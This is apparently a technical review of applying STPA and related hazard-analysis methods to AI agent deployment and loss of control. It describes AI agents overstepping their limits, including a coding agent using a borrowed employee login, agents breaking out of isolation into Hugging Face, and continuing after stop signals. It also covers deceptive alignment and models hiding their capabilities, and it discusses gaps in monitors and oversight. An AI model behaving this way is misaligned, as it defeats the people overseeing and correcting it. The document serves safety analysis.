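*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example from the coast of Washington state. A car-rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When the cars travelled by ferry with their engines off, every device worked as designed and disabled its car. The ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived to clear the decks.

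### Safety as a property of the whole system

STPA rests on an accident model that Leveson calls STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It treats safety as an emergent property, one that comes from how the parts of a system interact. Two aircraft can both be working perfectly and still be on course to collide, because the distance between them is not a property of either one. Air traffic control exists to keep that distance above a minimum. In STAMP, an accident happens when such control fails to keep the system within safe limits. Theo Klein, a Google engineer, calls accidents "a control problem, not a failure problem" in the company's *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*. A broken part is only one possible reason for the loss of control.

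The Mars Polar Lander was lost even though its legs, sensors and software all behaved as specified. The software had to shut down the descent engines when sensors in the legs detected touchdown. The sensors also picked up vibration when the legs unfolded during the descent. Engineers had started the software early to spread the load on the processor, so it was already running at that point. It registered the vibration as a landing and cut the engines about 40 metres above the surface. Nobody had specified how the software should handle the vibration.

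### The four steps

For the coding agent, the four steps of STPA go as follows:

1. Name the losses and hazards. A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as serious damage to the company's software. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. Here the hazard is that the agent acts on company systems beyond the permissions staff have given it.
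2. Draw the control structure, a map of who or what directs whom, with commands going down and feedback going up. The release team decides whether the agent may work on company systems. It receives test results before the release and monitoring reports afterwards.
3. List the unsafe control actions, which are commands that would lead to a hazard in some particular situation.
4. Write loss scenarios, which explain why someone would give an unsafe command, or why a safe one would not take effect.

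The hazard "the agent acts beyond its permissions" doesn't name a cause, so it covers the borrowed login whatever the agent's goals are. Leveson and Thomas warn against hazards such as "brake failure", because naming a cause so early makes others easy to overlook. The developer of the coding agent made much the same mistake by building subclaims A and B around conflicting goals. The analyst still has to choose the hazards, and the handbook suggests keeping the list to about seven to ten.

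Drawing the control structure can expose problems before the analysis itself begins. Google, which teaches STPA to its own engineers, reports that software developers usually design the command path carefully but spend less time, if any, on the feedback path. New teams often discover that feedback is missing or inadequate.

### Four ways to get a release decision wrong

A command can be unsafe because it is missing, because someone gives it when they should not, because it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or because it lasts too long or stops too soon. The release decision can go wrong in all four ways:

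| Form | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Missing | The team does not release a corrected version while the version in use is going beyond its permissions |
| Given when it should not be | The team releases an agent that will go beyond its permissions in use |
| Wrong time or order | The team releases the agent before security staff have limited its access |
| Wrong duration | The team leaves the release in force after the agent has started going beyond its permissions |

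For this decision, the FMEA listed only a manager's premature approval. The table adds cases in which the team follows its procedure exactly. It also includes harm from withholding a release, which is easy to overlook when people are mainly worried about the release itself.

Each entry describes the real situation and leaves out what the team believes about it. Leveson and Thomas require this because the next step covers beliefs, as possible causes. They also forbid removing an entry just because a safeguard exists. STPA assumes the worst case throughout, so the developer could not drop the second row by arguing that oversight would probably stop the agent.

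The handbook calls the four forms "provably complete". This is plausible in a narrow sense, because a command is either absent or present, and if present it can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But the four forms do not list the situations that make a command unsafe. An analyst who never considers what access the agent has would leave out the third row, even though the table would still have an entry for every form.

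### Two loss scenarios

The most common explanations for an unsafe command involve the process model, which is what a human controller believes, or a machine controller has stored or worked out, about the thing it controls. *A new approach to software safety using STPA* (Thomas, 2017) describes an Airbus A320 whose software allowed reverse thrust only after establishing that the aircraft was on the ground. The test required a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing-gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. In an unusual landing, the aircraft did not meet these conditions at first, so the software blocked reverse thrust for nine seconds and the pilots could not override it. The aircraft ran off the runway and caught fire.

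The release team can have a wrong process model too. Suppose the agent stays within its permissions in all 500 tests, but the testers used accounts with access to everything, so it never lacked a permission. The team assumes the agent will behave the same way at work and approves the release. A week later the agent is given a job it doesn't have permission to finish, and it takes an employee's login. The team's belief about the agent was the only thing wrong, since the tests ran properly, the report on them was accurate and the team followed its own rule for approval.

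In a second scenario, the release could stay in force too long because feedback reaches the release team late. A monitor correctly records each time the agent uses someone else's login, but the team sees its findings only in a monthly summary. If the agent does this four times a day, there will be about 120 cases before the team can react, compared with about four if the report were daily. The monitor and the summary both work as designed, so an FMEA of either might find nothing wrong.

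The first scenario suggests running tests in which the agent lacks a permission, and the second suggests faster reporting. Neither scenario explains why the agent takes logins. To explain that, an analyst would have to extend the control structure to training.

### Thomas's procedure for building scenarios

Writing loss scenarios is the least structured of the four steps. Practitioners liked the fixed forms for unsafe control actions but complained that scenarios felt ad hoc. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, offers a more formal procedure. The analyst first writes broad scenarios from four templates and looks for solutions at that level, then works out the detailed causes and looks for solutions to those. For the unsafe release of the coding agent, the templates give:

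| Where the problem lies | Scenario for the release decision |
|---|---|
| The controller's behaviour | The test report states that the agent goes beyond its permissions, but the team releases it anyway |
| The feedback | The agent will go beyond its permissions, but the test report does not show this |
| The path of the command | The team withholds the release, but an automatic update installs the agent anyway |
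| The controlled process | No release takes place, but the agent acts on live systems anyway, through an open connection in its test environment |

The last row closely resembles the Mythos 5 break-in. A developer who thought only about whether to approve a model could easily miss it.

The templates get their coverage from yes-or-no questions, as the partial remedy for fault trees does. The first question is whether the controller gave the unsafe command. If it did, the next is whether the feedback showed the true situation. If it did not, the next is whether the process received the command from somewhere else or only behaved as though it had. Thomas has versions for all four forms of unsafe control action, which makes 16 templates for each command. Every case involving that command and that situation should fit one of them, so a reviewer can see which are still empty. As with the fault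 tree, though, a branch can be present but contain little more than its label.

To fill in the details, the analyst considers causes that involve a failure and then causes that do not. Thomas uses the lander to show how the second group can lead to a discovery. Suppose the sensors report a touchdown while the craft is still in the air. If they have not failed, they must have detected vibration above their threshold. The analyst can therefore ask the engineers what could make the legs vibrate that much during the descent. Someone who knows the design might well answer that unfolding the legs or opening the parachute would.

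The same reasoning works for the coding agent. Suppose the agent passes the tests but will go beyond its permissions in use. If the tests worked as specified, the agent must have stayed within its permissions every time. It may never have lacked a permission during the tests, which leads to the borrowed login, or it may have recognised the tests and behaved accordingly, which leads to scheming. Asking why the agent passed could therefore turn up both the developer's main worry and the branch missing from its argument.

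STPA still relies on people to work out the causes. Thomas's simplest advice is to ask the experts on the system, who in one real project produced several causes in under 15 minutes. For more rigour, the analyst can go through a general model of a controller, checking its responsibilities, decision rules, beliefs, how it updates those beliefs, its current state and its other inputs. These headings narrow the search, but Thomas describes his examples as "not a checklist". He also already knew why the lander had crashed when he analysed it, which makes the right question much easier to find.

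### Whether FMEA and fault trees miss interactions

According to Leveson and Thomas, the older methods break a system into parts or events, analyse these separately and then combine the results. This is reliable only if the parts behave the same way alone as they do together, and if no feedback loops or other indirect interactions connect them. The handbook lists several accidents, including those of the ferry and the lander, and concludes that "decompositional analysis cannot identify these causes".

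Fault trees and FMEA can also describe accidents in which no part failed. A careful analyst could draw the lander's crash as a fault tree with an AND gate over three conditions: the legs vibrate as they unfold, the software is already reading the sensors, and it acts on a brief signal. None of these is a failed part, and the borrowed-login branch of the coding agent's tree has none either. In an FMEA, the analyst could list the landing software as an item and "mistakes vibration for touchdown" as its failure mode.

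One of the handbook's examples is an ordinary case for a fault tree. In 2013 an aircraft battery malfunctioned and gave off smoke. Valves should have directed the smoke out of the cabin, but the malfunction had also shut down the unit that powered the system controlling them. The malfunction was therefore a shared cause, like the factory tank's level sensor, because it both created the danger and disabled the protection against it.

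The reply is weaker as a claim that analysts would have found the problem before the crash. The three conditions in the lander's fault tree are easy to choose afterwards. Beforehand, an analyst doing an FMEA would have checked the legs, the sensors and the software in turn, and each would have passed. An analyst using STPA would arrive at "the software shuts down the engines while the lander is in the air" almost automatically by applying the four forms to one command. Thomas says that the lander's safety assessment relied on methods such as fault trees and FMECA, and overlooked a missing requirement that the software cut the engines only if it was receiving a landing signal at that moment. This is good evidence that competent analysts using the older methods can miss an interaction, though a single case cannot show that they usually do.

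STPA also has limitations. The handbook acknowledges that a control structure does not usually show physical relationships, such as how close two components are or how a fire would spread. If acid from the factory tank could drip onto the alarm's wiring, an analyst using FMEA to trace the effects of a leak might notice this before one using STPA to study commands and feedback. STPA also produces no probabilities, so it cannot show that a risk is below 1 in 40,000.

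### Evidence from ordinary engineering

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison with traditional techniques, their method, STPA, found all the causes the others found and many more, at much lower cost. The published evidence is encouraging, but much of it comes from people who developed, teach or use STPA, and it rarely allows a fair test of whether STPA finds everything the other techniques do.

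Google's pilot study is a good example of how much STPA can achieve with little effort. Mylius reports that two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied it to the reliability of a Google service and found defects. Doing the analysis earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". However, this is Google's own estimate, made after the incidents, and Mylius gives no figures for what another method would have found in the same time. Google evidently found the result convincing, since a USENIX article describes how Google's reliability engineers have adopted Leveson's accident model.

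*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a larger evaluation, for American aviation. About 20 experts from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) worked with others from NASA and from European, Brazilian and international aviation bodies. They learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already been through the standard safety process. After the analysis, they saw which safety problems had come up in service. Neither they nor the teams that had followed the standard process had known about these problems beforehand, so the exercise was blind in that respect.

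The participants found real flaws that the earlier teams had missed. Every question in the final surveys produced a majority of more than two-thirds, and everyone who answered said that STPA offered something beyond current practice. But the main results are opinions, without counts of what each method found. The STPA teams were also reviewing finished work, and a second review with any method might have found something new. Thomas co-wrote the handbook, and Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors at the FAA. The exercises were also small, and nobody applied STPA to a full certification, as their report acknowledges.

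The report also summarises an earlier comparison with a better design. In 2020 Thomas described separate teams of professionals who applied STPA, fault trees and FMEA to the same cooling system, which included automation and human operators. None of the teams knew about the serious incidents that had occurred after the real system went into service. Only the STPA analysis identified the design flaws behind those incidents. This is the most direct evidence that the choice of method matters, although the summary omits the number of teams and whether the other methods found anything that STPA missed.

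In a 2017 study, separate expert teams applied STPA and functional hazard analysis, a standard aviation method that starts from what each function does, to an unmanned aircraft with automatic collision avoidance. The study divided dangerous failures of coordination into nine categories. Functional hazard analysis did not cover five of them, and within the other four it missed 55% of the scenarios that STPA had identified. The 55% is a share of STPA's list, so it does not show whether functional hazard analysis found scenarios that STPA missed.

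Rolls-Royce engineers tried STPA in 2014 on an engine control system that had passed its reviews and flown for two years. They found 30 further causes of unsafe behaviour, and the company had to make several late design changes. Other engine control systems with the same intended functions went into service without STPA. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, two of the resulting incidents, each an unexpected shutdown of both engines, happened as the 2014 analysis had predicted. Such predictions are much stronger evidence for STPA than explanations given after an accident.

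A team at the helicopter maker Bell used STPA alongside the standard methods and planned to add the new findings to the existing documents. Some could not be added because functional hazard analysis had no way to express them, even once the team knew what they were. So at least one older method has trouble recording certain interactions as well as discovering them, though this does not show that a fault tree would have the same trouble.

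Thomas and Van Houdt's summary of 60 published uses of STPA in aviation is almost entirely favourable and mentions no hazard that an older method found and STPA missed. However, advocates of STPA chose which uses to include, and unsuccessful trials are less likely to be presented at conferences. The summary is good support for using STPA alongside FMEA and fault trees, but weaker support for replacing them.

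The results also depend on who does the analysis. Thomas and Van Houdt say a team typically needs an experienced facilitator, and that becoming one usually takes years of practice on large projects. Google struggled to teach people to draw a useful control structure in a two-day workshop, mainly because participants found it hard to choose the right level of detail. Thomas says his formal procedure depends less on the individual analyst but takes longer to learn.

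Even STPA enthusiasts disagree about how complete its output is. Slides from SREcon (2025), a conference for reliability engineers, describe the output as a "comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss". In *STPA for Program Management* (2025), two facilitators and a programme owner spent about 50 hours analysing a programme that curates training material about generative AI, and described their analysis as accurate but "not exhaustive".

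## What STPA and related methods found in the deployment of advanced models

Few people have applied STPA to advanced AI. Rismani and colleagues tried it on narrower systems in 2024. According to the essay *Engineering a Safer World*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute used one of Leveson's control diagrams that year as a starting point for modelling how people might lose control of AI. Two more detailed studies, from June 2025 and June 2026, concern much the same situation as the running example, in which an AI company lets an agent work on its internal software. Both studies relied on published documents because the researchers had no access to a real company's records.

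### A shutdown delayed by commercial pressure

Mylius started from a safety case sketch that Korbak and colleagues had published earlier in 2025. The agent in the sketch runs experiments for an AI company's researchers and can read secret code. Korbak and colleagues argue that safeguards would stop the agent from leaking the code even if it tried, which resembles subclaim C.

Mylius quickly narrowed the analysis to one of six possible losses, the loss of intellectual property, and one of 18 hazards, that the agent sends sensitive data outside the company. Mylius then drew up a control structure and a list of unsafe control actions, picked four of these actions for variety rather than importance, and wrote a loss scenario for each.

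In one scenario, the team that runs the safeguards detects an attempt to leak code but does not shut the agent down promptly, because the company wants to finish a high-priority research job and the team believes closer monitoring will be enough. Security staff lack the authority to insist on a shutdown when research managers resist, so the agent keeps running and the code leaks.

The monitor in this scenario detects the leak, but the oversight does not prevent the harm. A red-team exercise that measures how many leaks the monitor detects would still count this one as a success. To support subclaim C, the developer of the coding agent would also need evidence that somebody can stop the agent when stopping it is expensive.

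Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. The comparison with the sketch is weak evidence for this, because Korbak and colleagues never meant it to be exhaustive. Mylius acknowledges this and does not claim that only STPA could have found these causes. An experienced security manager might well have thought of commercial pressure without drawing a control structure. A fairer test would compare STPA with another method, using a finished safety case and giving both teams the same time. Mylius proposes a similar test, in which one or two people at an AI company would try STPA on a single threat, compare the results with the company's existing list, and record the resources used.

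Mylius also describes how to build a safety case from STPA results. The top claim divides into claims that each loss will not happen, and these divide into claims about hazards, unsafe control actions and loss scenarios. For the coding agent, one claim would be that it does not act beyond its permissions, which would cover the borrowed login. But any hazard missing from the list would also be missing from the safety case, and Mylius assumed that an earlier threat model had supplied the 18 hazards.

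### Commands without a named owner

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied three methods to a generic developer whose staff work with a coding agent. They consider control lost when people can no longer reliably constrain, check, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. An agent could cause this without having hidden goals.

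They decided against fault trees because, in their view, these trace harm to failed parts and assume a clear triggering event. They set FMEA aside because it deals with how individual components fail rather than how components interact. They also rejected probability estimates because there is no established way to break loss of control into steps, there are no past catastrophes to count, and tests of what models tend to do are immature.

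The objection about failed parts is too strong for fault trees, since the borrowed-login branch contains none. The objection about triggering events is more convincing, because a fault tree is an awkward way to represent code review that gets slightly more careless every month. Carlucci and colleagues did not try the methods they rejected, so their results are not evidence that those methods would have found less.

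Carlucci and colleagues used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a method from a 2015 thesis by Fleming, to check a developer's plans for oversight. The analyst takes a description of how people intend to run a system and checks whether each command has a controller and feedback, whether someone is responsible for each safety task, and whether the controllers' decisions fit together. AI companies do not publish such a description, so they wrote one from current law and from safety frameworks and reports by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

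Their control model had 21 rows, each with a controller, a command, the thing it controls and the feedback. They found about 50 gaps. Four commands had no named owner:

- setting and updating the rules on which sensitive systems the agent may use
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing quarterly summaries
- pausing or restricting the model, or switching to another, if confidence in it falls
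- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

California law requires the summaries and the incident reports. The published documents also describe several technical limits on the agent, such as restricted environments and lists of permitted commands, but not who writes the rules behind them. In the running example, staff might grant the coding agent one exception after another until it had far more access than when the developer tested it. Each exception could be reasonable, but nobody would be responsible for the combined access they gave the agent.

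Carlucci and colleagues also found that no one is named as having the authority to pause or restrict a model already in use when confidence in it falls. This is a serious omission, because a company would need that authority in an emergency. A senior safety officer, by contrast, may allow temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete. They describe this as a power to expand deployment with no matching power to contract it, but their own table also gives the officer "scaling decisions", which include restricting deployment.

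All of these are gaps in public documents. The researchers acknowledge that a company may have an owner for every command and not publish the name. The list is therefore more useful as a set of questions for an auditor than as a count of dangers.

### A stop command that arrives too late

For the STPA, Carlucci and colleagues drew a simple control structure with three controllers: a safety and security team, the engineer who uses the agent, and the agent, which changes the company's code. They derived 22 unsafe control actions from seven commands. In one, the agent runs commands beyond the scope of its task, which would include borrowing a login.

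The example they discuss at most length is a stop command from the safety team that arrives after the agent has already produced something harmful. The team may know that it should act but have to wait for approval, or the warning may be stuck in a queue. A stop command can prevent the harm only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time until harm

According to the documents used in the study, human review happens about 30 minutes after an interaction ends. Suppose the coding agent finishes a harmful change and an automatic process installs it ten minutes later. Even if the reviewer decides instantly, the stop command comes 20 minutes too late. Delaying the installation by half an hour would give the reviewer time to stop it, but making the monitor more accurate would not help.

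### Safeguards that weaken in ordinary use

The third method was the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which Erik Hollnagel set out in a 2012 book. The analyst maps the activities that make up people's work, including what each activity produces and which other activities depend on it. Then the analyst considers what would happen if several activities were at the lax end of acceptable at the same time. Carlucci and colleagues mapped six activities and described four ways in which good safeguards could lose their effect:

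- **Correlated drift:** Staff allow exceptions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same review requirements while the amount of code grows.
- **A change of model:** The company upgrades the agent overnight, but its monitoring is still set up for the old one.
- **Codebase saturation:** The agent's code, tests and documentation accumulate until reviewers judge its new work largely against its old work.
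- **Anchored review:** A reviewer reads the agent's explanation along with the code, and checks whether the two agree instead of judging the code independently.

Drift and saturation build up over months, whereas a new model creates a gap at once and anchoring can affect any review. Drift is particularly dangerous because the same pressures loosen every safeguard together. Suppose the engineer, the reviewer and the monitor each independently miss one problem in ten. One problem in 1,000 then gets past all three. If each becomes lax enough to miss two in ten, eight in 1,000 get past. The combined miss rate rises eightfold even though each safeguard's own rate only doubles, which might not alarm anyone.

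The researchers also reported two patterns they had discarded, which is useful and uncommon. In the first, data left the company as a side effect of ordinary work. They judged this unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed, but an analyst following STPA's rule on existing safeguards would have had to keep it. In the second, the systems that support oversight deteriorated, which turned out to be an ordinary software quality problem.

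Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge other limits. FRAM is meant for studying work as people actually do it, but the team had only descriptions of how the work should be done, and no operational data to confirm that any of the four patterns occurs. They also say that other analysts could plausibly draw a different control structure from the same documents and find different hazards. Finally, FRAM assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it does not suit an agent that deliberately works against its safeguards.

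They argue that testing the model alone would not have revealed any of their findings. This is almost true by definition, since such tests do not cover who may approve a shutdown. A comparison with an ordinary security review of the same company would be more informative.

### How few causes lie in the model

The table below sorts the causes in both studies by where they lie. "Organisation" covers authority, incentives and staffing. "Oversight process" covers monitoring, review, commands and the tools for carrying them out. For STECA, the table counts the three main patterns, because the researchers do not itemise all 50 gaps. For their STPA, it counts the 35 general causes in their final list.

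| Analysis | Organisation | Oversight process | Model's disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA by Mylius: 4 loss scenarios | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| STECA by Carlucci and colleagues: 3 patterns | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| STPA by Carlucci and colleagues: 35 causes | 5 | 27 | 3 |
| FRAM by Carlucci and colleagues: 4 patterns | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Total: 46 | 10 | 33 | 3 |

Some of these choices are debatable. An agent that misreads the scope of its task could count as a problem of disposition, and so could false feedback if the agent is its source. That would bring the disposition count to five out of 46. Two of Mylius's loss scenarios involve an agent that works against its overseers, but the causes given are weaknesses in the oversight, with no explanation of why the agent would behave that way.

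The last column lists three causes. One is a learned tendency to put finishing a task ahead of obeying a stop signal or waiting for full instructions. Another is how an agent might react to being shut down. The third is that an agent blocked by a restriction finds another way, possibly defeating a safety control. This is almost what happened with the borrowed login, and it was listed about three months before Anthropic published its assessment of the Mythos 5 break-in.

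That is a success for STPA, but probably not a discovery, because the study's sources included Anthropic's reports from April 2026, which already described models getting round restrictions. The entry also doesn't cover what in training produces the tendency or which situations bring it out. Still, a developer who compared subclaims A, B and C with this list would have had a good chance of noticing the missing branch.

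The count is low partly because of what the researchers chose to study. Mylius left out everything before deployment, and Carlucci and colleagues intended their analysis to complement tests of the model rather than replace them. Their results therefore bear mainly on subclaim C and little on A or B. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses STPA to tabulate causes of loss of control.

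### Language models as hazard analysts

Carlucci and colleagues had a language model propose loss scenarios for each unsafe control action, using Thomas's four templates. It produced about 250, which proved too detailed to use, so a separate instance of the model grouped them into the first version of the 35 general causes. The researchers checked the scenarios, but warn that a model's help can skew which ones people consider and does not guarantee full coverage. Grouping can also hide an unusual route inside a broad category.

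STPA lends itself to help from language models. *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023) describes an early experiment on a water heater. It used STPA partly because phrases such as "stopped too soon" are easy to turn into questions for a model. Mylius similarly argues that STPA is suitable because it breaks the work into small tasks and records how each result follows from the last, so a person can check what the model has done.

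Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, used ChatGPT to apply STPA to an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. They found it too unreliable to use without human intervention, but thought it might outperform human experts with a carefully designed process. ChatGPT also tended to give less comprehensive results, a serious drawback in a search for missing routes. Today's models are far more capable than the ChatGPT of early 2023, so these findings may no longer hold.

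*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in tests of a free tool on real STPA models, language models could complete tasks "with a high degree of accuracy". That is useful for saving engineers' time, but an accurate list of hazardous scenarios can still be incomplete. If a system has 40 such scenarios and a model correctly lists 20, the analysis still misses half of them.

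### A test of coverage

Measuring coverage requires a second list from people who have not seen the first. Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham obtained one through a war game at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, described in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (2026). The system was a group of surveillance drones partly controlled by AI. The defending team used STPA-Sec, a version of STPA for security, to anticipate attacks and choose protections. The attacking team, which knew less about the system, used a modified version to plan attacks.

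The attackers came up with 21 possible attacks, of which 20 were relevant to the system. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of the 21. They had identified most of the hazards the attackers identified but had missed one, that a drone becomes uncontrollable. Ten of the attacks at least partly succeeded.

Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec helps defenders anticipate attacks. The defenders anticipated ten, but their list was incomplete, so an argument that relied on its completeness would have failed. Coverage may even have been lower than 48%, because both teams used versions of the same method and any attack that neither thought of is missing from the count. The figure comes from one exercise about human attackers and does not apply to misaligned models, but the design of the exercise would. One team could list routes to misaligned behaviour for the coding agent, and another could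 do the same without seeing the first team's list.

### Investigations of the 2026 incidents

Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) is the counterpart of STPA for accidents that have already happened. An investigator draws the control structure, works out what each controller did, and asks why it seemed reasonable at the time. Investigators have applied CAST to the Boeing 737 Max and the Fukushima nuclear disaster. *The Case of the Misnamed Cities* (Barroso, 2026) applies it to a fault in Google Maps.

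In *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, Walsh and Schulker (2025) examined 100 AI incidents and found that they involved only seven kinds of loss and 14 hazards, none of them specific to AI. They then carried out a full CAST on one incident, in which a health system had used a model to pick patients for extra care. The Black patients enrolled were significantly sicker than the white patients. Engineers had trained the model to predict future costs from insurance claims, as a stand-in for medical need. Some groups use less care than they need, so the model underestimated how ill they were.

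The model had learned what it was trained to do, but the investigation still traced the harm to its causes. The engineers had chosen a poor proxy as the training target, administrators had approved a model they could not inspect, and nobody received feedback on how well it worked in practice. The method worked for a learned tendency here because the fault was in one explicit training target. Anthropic found no such single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour.

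Nobody appears to have published a CAST analysis of any of the serious AI incidents of 2026. One obvious candidate is the July incident in which OpenAI's models got past the controls isolating them from the internet during security tests and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is mainly about the agents themselves. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) uses "normal accident", a term from safety research for accidents that are to be expected in complex, tightly connected systems, but it is a commentary rather than an investigation.

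OpenAI's technical report contains material for a CAST. Agents had already communicated with one another in unexpected ways in May, and had compromised an internal system in early July, causing an outage. Investigators using CAST would ask who knew about these events, what they thought was happening, and whether they had the authority to stop the tests. One of the report's lessons about the models is that persistence is valuable but "can amplify misalignment".

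Dispositions feature much more in accounts of incidents than in the two studies of deployment. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reviews 22 incident records and finds that in 13 the agent carried on rather than stopping or asking for help. It also quotes an independent finding that the agents in the July incident "knew hacking Hugging Face was out of scope". Carrying on is not always evidence of a disposition, because an agent may have no way to stop. In one record, an agent tried to stop, but the software running it ignored the attempt.

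Better records would make the causes easier to separate. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that existing reporting processes do not capture enough about incidents involving agents, such as the instructions the user gave. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as "nascent". It notes that Mylius used language models in 2024 to suggest causes for fault trees from incident reports, which could speed up the work. But a model can only use what the report contains, and a report that omits the agent's instructions will not show whether the agent ignored a limit or never received one.

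## Where a learned disposition fits in a control structure

The two deployment studies mainly examined what surrounds a model, so we can learn little from them about how well STPA handles a learned disposition. To apply STPA to a disposition, an analyst first has to decide where it belongs in the control structure. There are at least three possible places, and the borrowed login fits all of them.

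### Three places for the borrowed login

The simplest choice is to treat the agent as the controlled process and the release team as its controller. The disposition then appears as an error in the team's process model, because the team wrongly believes that the agent stays within its permissions. The earlier loss scenario about test accounts with access to everything took this form. The analyst has to name who holds the false belief and which feedback should have corrected it, and FMEA has no column for either. But an analyst will see this belief as a hazard only if they already suspect that the agent might exceed its permissions.

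The agent is also a controller, because it gives commands that change the company's code. Carlucci and colleagues drew it in both roles, below the engineer and above the codebase. In STPA, a controller has a process model and a control algorithm. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes the control algorithm as the part that picks an action given the controller's beliefs. A disposition would belong to the control algorithm.

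On this placement, the unsafe control action is that the agent runs a command under an employee's login without permission. The agent might wrongly believe it has permission, or it might know it doesn't and rank finishing the job higher. A clearer message about permissions would solve only the first problem.

The Mythos 5 break-in shows how hard it can be to tell a faulty process model from a faulty decision rule. The model's belief that its surroundings were simulated looks like a faulty process model, but its bias towards continuing, which is part of the decision rule, had apparently shaped that belief. The Mars lander's software also had a faulty process model, but the fault came from a vibrating leg, not from a bias towards switching off the engines. An analyst who assumes that a language model's beliefs are similarly independent of its decision rule might recommend better feedback and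 leave the main cause in place.

Engineers can read the lander's control algorithm in its code, and much of a pilot's in the training manual, but nobody has written down the agent's control algorithm.

For the third placement, the analyst draws training itself as a control loop. The developers are the controller, the weights are the controlled process, rewards and training examples are the commands, and test results are the feedback. Commands in this loop can go wrong in the usual four ways:

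| Form | Unsafe control action in training |
|---|---|
| Missing | Developers give no penalty when the agent uses a login that nobody gave it |
| Given when it should not be | Developers give full marks for a repair that the agent made with a borrowed login |
| Wrong time or order | Developers teach the agent to respect permissions, then train it on harder jobs that reward ignoring them |
| Wrong duration | Developers keep retraining against one set of tests until the agent behaves well only on those tests |

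FMEA missed the case in the second row because the grader was performing its stated function. An analyst using STPA considers when a command would be unsafe even if given correctly, so they can list a properly awarded mark as unsafe, but they still have to think of the situation in which it would be.

The feedback in this loop has a weakness that an ordinary thermostat does not share. A thermostat measures the temperature it controls. Developers want to control a disposition, but they can measure only what the model does in situations they have set up. Let π₁ be the rule "finish the job by permitted means" and π₂ the rule "finish the job". If every job in the set S of training and test situations has a permitted solution that is also the easiest one, then

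π₁(s) = π₂(s) for every s in S

Both rules earn the same reward and pass the same tests, so the developers cannot tell from the feedback which one the model has learned. Control engineers call a system unobservable when different internal states produce the same outputs.

Few analysts have included the training loop in their control structures. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) surveyed 31 papers on STPA and machine learning and found only two that modelled development as well as operation. They point out that observing failures in operation may not reveal their causes, which can lie in the data or the training process. Their version of STPA, DeepSTPA, adds loops for each stage from data preparation to deployment and for the layers inside the network. They tried it on an automatic emergency brake that learns from rewards. Their analysis is a useful precedent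 for the third placement, but the brake is an easier case than the coding agent because engineers can say fairly exactly when a car should brake.

### Six false beliefs about an AI

The first placement has had the most detailed treatment, from Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. (This is Steve Barrett, not the Barrett of ASI-PATH.) They took a simple control system in which people oversee a process that contains an AI. They went round the loop one component at a time and wrote down how an advanced AI could make each component inadequate. Safety staff can use the resulting table as a set of prompts when they write loss scenarios. Six scenarios concern the human controllers' process model:

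| Scenario | What the controllers believe | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Outer misalignment | Training rewarded the intended goal | It rewarded a slightly different goal, and the tests did not separate the two |
| Inner misalignment | The model pursues the intended goal | It acquired another goal in training but behaves well on the tests |
| Deceptive alignment | Tests have confirmed that the model is aligned | It recognises tests, behaves well in them, and pursues its own aims when detection is unlikely |
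| Underestimated capability | The safeguards are strong enough for this model | It is more capable than they think, perhaps because it hid its abilities |
| Overestimated capability | The model can do the job | It cannot, and people are relying on it |
| Unnoticed change of conditions | The model will behave as it did in training | Conditions have changed, and so has its behaviour |

The first row fits the coding agent closely. The developer wanted jobs finished by permitted means but rewarded the agent for finishing them, and the tests did not distinguish between the two. A developer who compared this row with subclaims A and B might well have noticed the missing branch nine months before Anthropic published its assessment of the break-in.

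However, STPA did not generate the six scenarios. Alignment researchers had been writing for years about outer misalignment, inner misalignment, deceptive alignment and models that hide their abilities. Barrett and colleagues took the category "the controller misunderstands the process" from STPA and filled it by listing things that people might misunderstand about an AI, such as its goals, its abilities and whether it knows its own circumstances. An STPA expert who had read no alignment research would have had the same category but much less to put in it. The category is still useful because it connects a known worry to particular people and to the feedback that should have warned them.

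Barrett and colleagues say that their framework does not attempt to address alignment, presumably meaning that it does not help anyone give a model the right goals. They analysed only the operating phase, which leaves out the training loop, and they excluded automated AI controllers, which leaves out the second placement. They call the table preliminary and say that, as far as they know, no hazard analysis method can guarantee finding every route to loss of control.

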